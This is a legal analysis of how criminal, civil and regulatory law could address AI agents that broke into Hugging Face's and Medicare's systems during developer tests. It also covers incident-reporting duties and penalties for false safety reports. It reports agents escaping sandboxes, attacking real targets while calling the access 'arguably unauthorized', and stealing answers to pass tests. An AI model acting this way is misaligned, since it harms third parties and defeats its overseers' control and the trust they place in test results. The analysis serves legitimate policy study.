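| The accused intended to get access to a program or data | Yes | Yes, but only to the practice targets |
| The intended access was unauthorised | Yes | No, because OpenAI had set up the practice targets for this purpose |
| The accused knew that it was unauthorised | Yes | No |

The prosecution would not have to show that the employees had Hugging Face in mind, because under the Act the intention need not concern any particular computer. But it would have to show that the employees intended *some* unauthorised access. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reaches the same conclusion and identifies a possible gap in the law where a company is negligent or reckless in releasing a dangerous system.

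Two other, more serious offences in the Act look more promising because they cover people who are reckless about the harm they cause. One concerns interference with computers and the other serious damage, for example to health services or the economy. But both require the person to know that the act itself is unauthorised, and employees running an approved test on their own company's equipment would not know that.

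The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in title 18 of the U.S. Code. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. When an AI agent is involved, a court must first decide who accessed the computer.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon objected to the assistant using its site and won an injunction, which the appeals court overturned. The judges held that only a person can "access" a computer under the statute, and that the assistant was a tool. It was therefore probably the customer who had accessed Amazon, not Perplexity, whose servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

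OpenAI set the agents' task itself, with no customer involved, and the agents worked from OpenAI's own systems. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a company might be responsible for access if it exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. So a court could quite easily find that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's computers.

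It would be much harder to find that OpenAI had done so *intentionally*. According to a news report on Stockopedia, one of the judges at the Perplexity hearing asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If an agent is only a tool, the intention has to come from the people using it, and OpenAI's employees intended to run a contained test. Because this statute is mainly a criminal law, the Ninth Circuit also resolves its ambiguities in the defendant's favour, even in civil cases.

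Three American lawyers, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), think in *AI Gone Rogue* that a prosecution is plausible. They rely on a provision of the Act that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A company that switches off safeguards while its test environment is still connected to the outside may well be reckless about damage, but the access itself must still be intentional.

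The lawyers' main precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled far more computers than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not intended the damage. But Morris had written the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's employees had tried, however inadequately, to keep their agents out.

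A prosecutor would have a better case if the employees had been practically certain that the agents would attack outsiders. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites a research paper from May, with OpenAI co-authors, about the test that OpenAI was running. One model had succeeded 210 times, but in 90 of those it exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI should have known from this result that agents would stray from their instructions, but it is far from proof that anyone expected them to attack another company.

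In June President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. The order can affect which cases prosecutors pursue, but they must still prove intent.

### Whose intentions count as the company's?

Companies can commit these offences too. A company has no mind of its own, so courts use rules of corporate attribution to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

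American federal courts use a broad rule called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee of any rank commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts also add together what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. A prosecutor could likewise combine what one OpenAI team saw in May with what another was doing in July. But that would show only that OpenAI knew of a risk, since no employee intended the break-in.

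For a long time, English law was much narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised discounted washing powder but run out of the discounted packs, and a customer had to pay full price. The branch manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had been careful and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager counted as another person because he was too junior to be part of the company's directing mind and will.

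Parliament has since widened the rule twice. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, companies have been criminally liable since December 2023 for fraud and other economic crimes committed by their senior managers. On June 29, less than two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every offence. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The company is liable only if the manager acted within their actual or apparent authority, but it cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence.

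The head of a large research team at OpenAI would probably be a senior manager, but the new rule still requires that person to have committed a crime. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, the police could at least have arrested the employee, but they cannot arrest an AI agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it treats AI systems as objects, which cannot have legal duties.

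Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company itself can be at fault. Prosecutors can prove its intention or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. However, the Code is still written for cases where an employee, agent or officer carried out the forbidden act. "Agent" here means someone who acts for the company, and a court would be unlikely to count software as one.

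The Australian law professor Elise Bant goes further. Her theory of "systems intentionality" holds that a company's intentions show in the systems it adopts and keeps using. On this theory, a bank that keeps a billing system that predictably overcharges customers intends to overcharge them, even if no individual employee does. The theory is meant to capture conduct like that in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case about a college that dropped two checks protecting people from unsuitable enrolments, although it knew the risk. Enrolments soared, and Australia's High Court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

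Under Bant's theory, OpenAI would probably not be guilty of the July intrusion. Its testing system included measures to keep the agents off the internet, which suggests it intended to avoid break-ins. But OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and that such cheating had become more common. If it knowingly kept a training system that taught agents to break into computer systems to get answers, the next intrusion would look intentional under that theory.

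### Treating the agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes a more direct solution. As Slabe describes it, when a company controls and benefits from an AI system, the law would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it does an employee's. A court would infer the necessary state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. The prosecution would have to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the company could dispute those elements, but good safeguards would not be a defence.

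OpenAI had enough control over the agents to satisfy an ordinary reading of this test. It chose their task, supplied the computers and could shut them down. It is less clear that OpenAI benefited, because stolen answers make a test of ability less accurate, and OpenAI found that much of the agents' effort did nothing to improve their scores. A court could say that OpenAI benefited from its testing programme as a whole, but on that reasoning nearly everything a company's AI did would be for the company's benefit.

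State of mind would be the hardest element to establish. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee wrote this and then carried on, it would be strong evidence of guilt. It is less clear what such words prove about a model, as Anthropic discovered when it had to withdraw its first explanation. Anthropic later restarted the models at various points in the record and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, mostly continued its attack as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

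Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. A human tester who honestly believed that the company was part of the exercise would not be guilty under section 1, because the tester would not know that the access was unauthorised. A jury would have to decide whether Claude had believed this or had only written as though it did. Anthropic's own specialists found such questions difficult, and a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

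### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would follow the model of section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made it an offence to fail to prevent fraud. This would avoid the question of the agent's mental state. Under section 199, the prosecution must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

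Slabe's offence has two elements. An AI system's conduct must have caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and the defendant company must have developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes use inside the company, so the offence would cover harm caused during an internal test. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

A prosecution under section 199 still needs a human fraudster, whereas Slabe's proposal requires only harm, so nobody would have to fit an agent's conduct into the definition of a crime written for people. The trial would be mostly about the company's safeguards.

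OpenAI clearly developed and deployed its agents. It could argue in its defence that it had isolated the tests and repaired the affected system after the security problem in early July. But one of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access six weeks before the attack, and OpenAI had resumed testing without understanding the danger. Its own alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI would struggle to show that these precautions were reasonable when it was testing the models' ability to hack.

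Anthropic could say that an outside company, Irregular, built the tests and that the models were supposed to have no internet connection. It would then have to explain how it checked Irregular's work and why it did not discover the January incident until August.

The wording applies only to a defendant that both developed and deployed the system, so it would not cover a bank that carelessly used another company's agent. Yet the bank may be the only company that could have limited the agent's access. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the bank, but a developer would then need some protection when a deployer ignored its instructions.

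### Letting a victim's claim reach the jury

Hugging Face's existing rights to sue are weak. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims only against someone who has violated it, so a claimant must prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI was using the model internally and had not supplied it to anyone.

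Another obstacle is that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database. It damages nothing, but the company has to spend a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. Much of the cost of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be of this kind.

Ramakrishnan wants a wider duty of care that would require developers to guard against creating agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision, although they had lost only money. The bank allegedly had reason to know that this employee might commit fraud. Unlike the bank, OpenAI had made its agents, and after May it had similar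 reason to worry about them.

His malfunction rule would then help the claimant with proof by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's obvious malfunction. For an agent, the malfunction would be behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. The claimant would still have to prove that the carelessness caused the loss, and the developer could respond with evidence of its precautions.

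The rule would be enough to get Hugging Face's case to a jury. A negligence claim could also reach an outside testing firm that carelessly left a model connected to the internet. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to a rule making developers answer for their models as employers answer for their employees, because that rule would not reach the testing firm, which is not the model's employer.

| | Diamantis | Slabe | Ramakrishnan |
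| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who brings the case? | The state | The state | The victim |
| What must they prove? | Control, benefit and every element of an existing crime, with the AI's conduct and inferred state of mind counting as the company's | The company developed and deployed an AI system that caused enough harm | A breach of duty that caused loss, which a jury may infer was careless from the model's behaviour |
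| To what standard? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | Balance of probabilities |
| Do good safeguards help the company? | No | Yes, if the company proves they were reasonable | Yes, as evidence of reasonable care |
| Result on the Hugging Face facts | Doubtful, because benefit and state of mind are hard to prove | Probable conviction, if the harm is above the threshold | The claim reaches a jury, if Hugging Face sues |

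Ramakrishnan's rule is the easiest of the three to adopt, because judges could develop it without a new statute. But it does nothing if the victim would rather work with the developer than sue it, or never finds out about the intrusion. Both happened in 2026, and the companies may have had no legal duty to report these incidents.

### Is a new crime fair to developers?

Slabe's proposal would require a defendant to prove its innocence on the most important question in the trial, whether it took reasonable care. If the jury thought that OpenAI's precautions were equally likely to have been reasonable or unreasonable, it would have to convict, whereas in a civil negligence case it would have to find for the defendant. The state could therefore win on the question of care slightly more easily than Hugging Face could, although a conviction carries more blame than an award of damages.

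Slabe replies that the company has the evidence. English courts have accepted similar rules in safety cases. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld a law that makes an employer prove it did everything reasonably practicable to keep people safe. The reversed burden is also easier to justify for a company facing a fine than for a person facing prison.

A milder rule would require the company to produce some evidence that it took reasonable precautions, and the prosecution would then have to disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. The company would still have to disclose its records to use the defence, but it would be acquitted if they left the jury unsure. This seems the better rule if a conviction is meant to carry real condemnation. It would make the case against OpenAI harder to prove, though the warnings in May would still be strong evidence.

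Slabe also leaves the harm threshold undefined, though it would largely determine which incidents count as crimes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act uses $5,000 of loss in a year as one of its thresholds, and counts the cost of responding to an intrusion. The Hugging Face incident must have exceeded that, but it fell far short of the $1bn property-damage threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes. A low threshold could make an agent's expensive booking error a crime, while a high one would let a developer off because the victim had contained the attack quickly.

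It would be better to define the offence by what the agent did. California's law on AI safety frameworks already does something similar. It covers the risk that a model with no meaningful human oversight will carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A failure-to-prevent offence could list a few acts of this kind, such as getting into another organisation's computers without permission, and apply regardless of the agent's state of mind. Whether OpenAI was guilty would then not depend on Hugging Face's good luck or quick response, though the sentence could.

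Another objection is that developers cannot foresee everything an agent will do. It is strongest against Diamantis's proposal, under which even excellent safeguards would be no defence. Under Slabe's, the company could argue that no reasonable developer would have guarded against behaviour that nobody had seen before. Juries may still find an accident more predictable in hindsight than it was. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment before they reduce any safeguards, which would help a jury see what the company knew at the time. Mishcon de Reya expects that, after the Hugging Face incident, the next company will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an intrusion.

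Some critics accept that a developer should pay for any harm its agents do, but think that no-fault rules belong in civil law. If a farmer's cattle get out and trample a neighbour's crops, the farmer may have to pay for the damage however good the fence was, but it would be strange to convict the farmer of deliberately destroying the crops. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) nevertheless proposes some strict-liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm, because otherwise an agent could commit a crime that nobody is responsible for.

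The critics are right about Krook's proposal, and largely right about Diamantis's. American courts already convict companies that had good safeguards, but only when an employee has committed a crime. With an AI agent, nobody may have done anything blameworthy, and then paying the victim is enough. Slabe's offence differs because it depends on whether the company was careless. The farmer in the cattle case had heard in May that the animals could open the gate, and put them back in the same field in July.

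## How should broken safety commitments and false reports be punished?

Suppose a developer with $40bn in annual turnover has published a safety framework in which it promises to check, before every release, whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. To meet a launch date, it skips the check on one model, then tells the public that the model passed. The developer has broken its promise and lied about it, but nobody misuses the model, so there is no injured person who could sue.

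Tort law provides a remedy for lies through the tort of deceit, but only if the claimant relied on the lie and lost something as a result. The leading English case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company stated in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. The authorities refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and an investor sued the directors. The House of Lords held that a false statement is deceit only if the person making it knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The directors won because they had honestly believed their statement.

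The developer's lie could meet that test, but few people could show a loss, because most readers of a safety framework have not bought anything because of it. A business customer might have, and could perhaps recover the difference in value between a tested model and an untested one, but that sum would not reflect the danger to everyone else.

Unless someone later misuses the model, only the state is likely to act against a developer that breaks a safety commitment or files a false report. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that allow this. A developer can break these laws by failing to publish a safety framework, follow it or report an incident, or by lying about any of these.

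### What the new laws impose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish a framework for their most powerful models and comply with it. One clause sets a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish the framework, failing to comply with it, failing to report incidents or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers of equally powerful models also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause mentions only the large ones.

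New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text, follows California's law closely but allows penalties of up to $3m for each violation after the first. It expressly gives private people no right to sue over a violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The office can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contact details, or for leaving false information in it.

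In the EU, the European Commission both investigates and fines developers. *Article 101* of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out one way to comply with the Act. The table uses the code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

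| | California and New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not publishing a framework | A violation | Often no breach, because the code asks only for a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce severe risks |
| Not following it | A violation | A breach if the developer thereby fails in its legal duty to assess and reduce severe risks |
| Not reporting an incident | A violation after 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | A breach if the developer delays unduly; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
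| Lying | A violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | A breach if the developer misleads the Commission when it formally asks for information |
| State of mind | None for the first three; carelessness is enough for a false statement | Intention or negligence |
| Who enforces | The state's Attorney General | The Commission |
| Maximum | $1m per violation in California; $1m and then $3m in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

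The American laws hold a developer to whatever it promised. The European law requires developers to reduce risk even if they promised nothing, and treats a developer's framework mainly as evidence of how it meets that duty. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the European Commission that the model's developer has broken the rules.

None of the three laws creates a crime, but prosecutors might be able to use older offences. In New York, knowingly filing a false written statement with a public office is a crime, and a more serious one if the filer intends to defraud the state. A deliberately false incident report under the RAISE Act would seem to qualify, but a false claim on the developer's own website would not, because the developer has not filed it with anyone.

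### Thirteen minutes of revenue

A developer with $40bn in turnover takes in about $4.6m an hour, so the most it could owe California for skipping the weapons check is about 13 minutes' revenue. If it committed each of the four breaches once, it could owe California $4m and New York up to $10m, a total of about three hours' revenue. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be about eleven days' revenue.

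Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, according to a California Assembly analysis. In New York, the maximum fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original sums would have been small for the largest developers. If launching a week early is worth an extra $20m to the company, it would profit from skipping the check even if it were certain to pay the current maximum in both states.

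For a small company, the EU's €15m alternative matters more than the percentage. A start-up with €20m in turnover could in theory owe three quarters of that turnover in fines.

A low maximum penalty is easier to defend for a broken promise than for a lie. An Attorney General's lawsuit would bring bad publicity, and a finding that the developer ignored its own framework would help anyone who later sued it for negligence. These consequences may matter more to the company than $1m, but they depend on people finding out what the developer did, which a lie is meant to prevent.

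Suppose the developer in the example has skipped the check and must decide what to write in its report on the new model. If it admits the omission, it may owe California $1m. If it claims to have run the check and the Attorney General finds out, it may owe $2m, $1m each for the omission and the lie. At these maximums, lying costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in two. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty for the lie alone would have to exceed $9m for honesty to cost less. SB 53 doesn't allow a penalty that large, because it sets the same limit for a lie as for publishing a document late.

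### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that state law arguably would not have required the disclosure (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1bn of property. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1bn.

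The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls. Three conditions have to be met together:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they may simply have used every means they could find, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide it.

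2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably satisfied.

3. The incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They find this the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial harm is a long way from mass death.

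KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states less cautiously that the law did not require OpenAI to report, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second claim goes too far, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a hacking test is not obviously one of those. OpenAI may therefore have had a duty to report, though this is doubtful.

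The gap was partly deliberate. The same amendments that cut California's penalty also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether an incident shows deception or a greater risk of catastrophe until someone investigates it, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. They would require a report when an incident is unexpected, reveals an advanced ability in a dangerous field, or shows that safety measures failed. Theft of a model or loss of control over it would count even if no one was hurt. Regulators could investigate incidents and update the list of reportable incidents. At present, a report to California needs little more than the date, a short description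 and the reasons why the incident qualifies.

Their proposal would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, but that seems acceptable when a report is short and confidential. The proposal would also make the penalties fairer. A developer's lawyers could honestly disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion met the current definition, and it would be wrong to punish the company heavily for choosing an answer that a court later rejects. If the law instead required a report whenever a model enters another organisation's computers without permission, a developer that kept quiet would have much less excuse.

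The EU's code of practice comes closer to this. Under the code, developers should file an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The report must describe the harm and the chain of events, and an analysis of the causes follows later.

The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents, which occurred during the companies' tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January.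 A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The code partly supports the Commission, because signatories accept that they should manage risk during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. The companies may also point out that the Commission's power to fine them began on August 2, after the Hugging Face intrusion. If the Commission asked formally, a misleading reply could separately lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover, even if the tests turn out to be exempt.

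### Eighty-three days in Australia

A less dramatic intrusion shows more clearly what a reporting law needs to cover. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on June 19 it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data.

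Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

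Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called OpenAI's breach of Medicare unacceptable and told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. He also said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that the company's agents may have compromised three other government systems. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

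The delay had two causes, which require different rules. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not address that failure of monitoring. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency.

California's 15 days would have run out on August 27 at the latest, and the EU code's five days on August 17. New York's 72 hours would have ended on August 15, if the RAISE Act had been in force. But the breach injured nobody, and there is little sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so it was probably not a critical safety incident in either state. Under the European and American rules, a report would also have gone to the wrong place. Developers must report to an office in California or New York, or to authorities in the EU, but they don't have to tell the organisation that their agent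 has broken into. Data breach laws usually require the hacked organisation to report, which it cannot do until it notices the breach.

Australia could fill this gap with a duty to tell the victim within a few days. A civil penalty for each day of delay would suit that duty, because its purpose is to warn the victim sooner.

OpenAI's email was late but does not seem to have been false. OpenAI called the problem a "security vulnerability", but it also explained that the model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. If OpenAI had written that while knowing that the model had copied patient records, many people would want a prosecution rather than a daily penalty.

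### Where the law treats lies as worse than accidents

Prosecutors made a similar distinction in the case of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that General Motors owned. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day Cruise sent the federal road safety regulator a written report that described the collision but left out the dragging, which many of its employees already knew about.

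In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises. For three years Cruise had to cooperate and run a programme to make its reporting reliable. The regulator had already imposed a $1.5m civil penalty over the same reporting failures. The injured woman reportedly received at least $8m in a settlement.

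No one prosecuted Cruise for the dragging itself. Its engineers had failed to foresee an unusual accident, a kind of mistake that negligence law handles well. But anyone can see why leaving the dragging out of the report was wrong without knowing how a self-driving car works. The criminal fine was a third of the civil penalty and less than SB 53's maximum, so it can't have added much deterrence by itself. California had already imposed the harshest sanction three weeks after the crash, when it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented how safe they were.

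The federal offence that Cruise admitted covers false records meant to influence a matter that a federal agency is handling. An AI developer that deceived a federal investigator about its tests could also commit this offence. A false report to California's emergency services office would not normally be covered, because that office is a state body. No general federal law yet requires AI developers to report incidents, so the offence would not cover most of the reports they now have to make.

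Britain wrote the same distinction into its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027. If a self-driving car does not meet the required standard, the regulator can order the company behind it to fix the fault or compensate people, impose a civil penalty, or withdraw permission for the car to drive itself. But the company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it has to provide. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information concerned.

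The prosecution does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A firm whose engineer hid a bad result from everyone else could use this defence, while a firm that kept careless records might not be able to.

The Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media and search services, is more lenient about mistakes. A company that breaches the Act's main safety duties can face a civil penalty of up to £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. When the regulator, Ofcom, formally demands information, a company commits a crime if it knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is false in an important respect. Failing to answer can also be a crime. Some safety failures are crimes too, including ignoring certain Ofcom orders about protecting children. Ofcom also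 often prefers civil penalties to prosecution. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions.

One good reason to draw the line here is that experts can reasonably disagree about whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough, and a jury would find it hard to settle that argument beyond reasonable doubt, but whether the developer ran a test it claims to have run is an ordinary question of fact. Another is that regulators depend on the companies for most of what they know, so one false report can undermine every decision they base on it.

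Half-truths are the weak point of prosecuting false reports. Anyone writing a report has to choose what to leave out, and an executive who fears prosecution may let lawyers edit it until it is useless. Cruise's omission was easy to judge because the dragging was the most important thing that happened. It would be much harder to judge a developer that reported a 3% failure rate without mentioning that it had excluded some difficult questions. A criminal offence should therefore cover false statements of fact and the omission of facts that the law specifically requires, but not forecasts or opinions about how dangerous a model might become.

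### Claims to investors and customers

If a developer that sells shares exaggerates its safety to investors, American securities law applies as well as the laws on AI frameworks. The penalty under securities law depends heavily on the developer's state of mind.

An AI company might raise money by falsely claiming "we check every model for weapons risks before release". If someone carelessly failed to confirm the claim, the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek a civil penalty. If managers knew it was false or were reckless, investors who lost money can usually sue as well. Making the false claim wilfully is a crime, for which a company can be fined up to $25m.

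Investors still have to show that the lie mattered to the price of their shares, and courts usually dismiss complaints about vague assurances such as "safety is our priority". Even so, Massey Energy's shareholders received a $265m settlement after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. They had sued the company for telling them that it put safety first. A developer's shareholders could have a similar claim if a disaster revealed that it had invented its test results. But the money compensates investors, while people outside the company bear the risk that the tests were supposed to reduce.

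Consumer law requires less proof. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, even if the company believed it. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of falsely claiming that the scanners could detect all weapons. Evolv settled without paying a fine, though it had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

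The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order forbidding more of them, and breaking that order is expensive. Facebook paid $5bn in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. In Britain, misleading consumers can be a crime even without dishonesty, although a trader that exercised due diligence has a defence.

Wilfulness can also turn an unsafe practice into a crime. American mine operators normally pay civil penalties for breaking safety standards, but a wilful breach is an offence. Prosecutors charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, with conspiring to break the standards and with lying to investors about the company's compliance. In 2015 a jury convicted him of the conspiracy, a minor offence, but acquitted him of lying, a felony. Lies are often easier to identify than safety failures, but intent to deceive can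 still be hard to prove. Massey's statement that it did not condone violations was general enough to leave room for doubt.

Courts give the word "wilful" several meanings. In *Bryan v United States* (1998), about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. The court that heard Blankenship's appeal held that reckless disregard of the mine safety standards was enough. Under the Florida consumer statute that the state is using against OpenAI, a company can act wilfully if it should have known better. If legislators add a criminal offence to SB 53, they should write "knowing that it is false" to avoid disputes over what "wilful" means.

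Such an offence would fit the example at the start of this section. The developer would pay a civil penalty for skipping the weapons check, and prosecutors could also charge it for reporting a false result if they could prove that the people responsible for the statement knew the check had not been done. If the result was false because a manager had honestly misread a spreadsheet, the civil penalty would be enough.

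### Would developers promise less?

A developer cannot be punished for breaking a promise to run the weapons check if it never made one, so any penalty for ignoring a framework gives companies a reason to write weaker ones.

KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition between the companies is a better explanation for such an important decision than a maximum penalty of $1m. Larger penalties would, however, increase the temptation to weaken such promises.

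Something similar happened with privacy in California. Since 2004 the state has required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, but companies decide most of what the policy says. A company can comply by announcing that it may share its customers' data with almost anyone. In 2018 the state passed another law giving consumers rights that do not depend on the policy, including the right to stop a company from selling their data.

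SB 53 resembles the earlier privacy law. A framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities and responds to incidents, but the developer decides how strict to be. Suppose one company promises to test its models every week and misses a week. Another promises to test "when appropriate" and does so once a year. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, even though it tests far more often. New York's law requires more detail, so vague promises are harder to write, but it doesn't require developers to set demanding standards.

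A legal minimum would remove most of this unfairness. If the law required a test every three months, the second company would be breaking it whatever its framework promised, and it would gain nothing by staying vague. The EU has partly set such a minimum with its duty to assess and reduce severe risks. Its code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the minimum should rise as the best developers improve. However, signatories still write their own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

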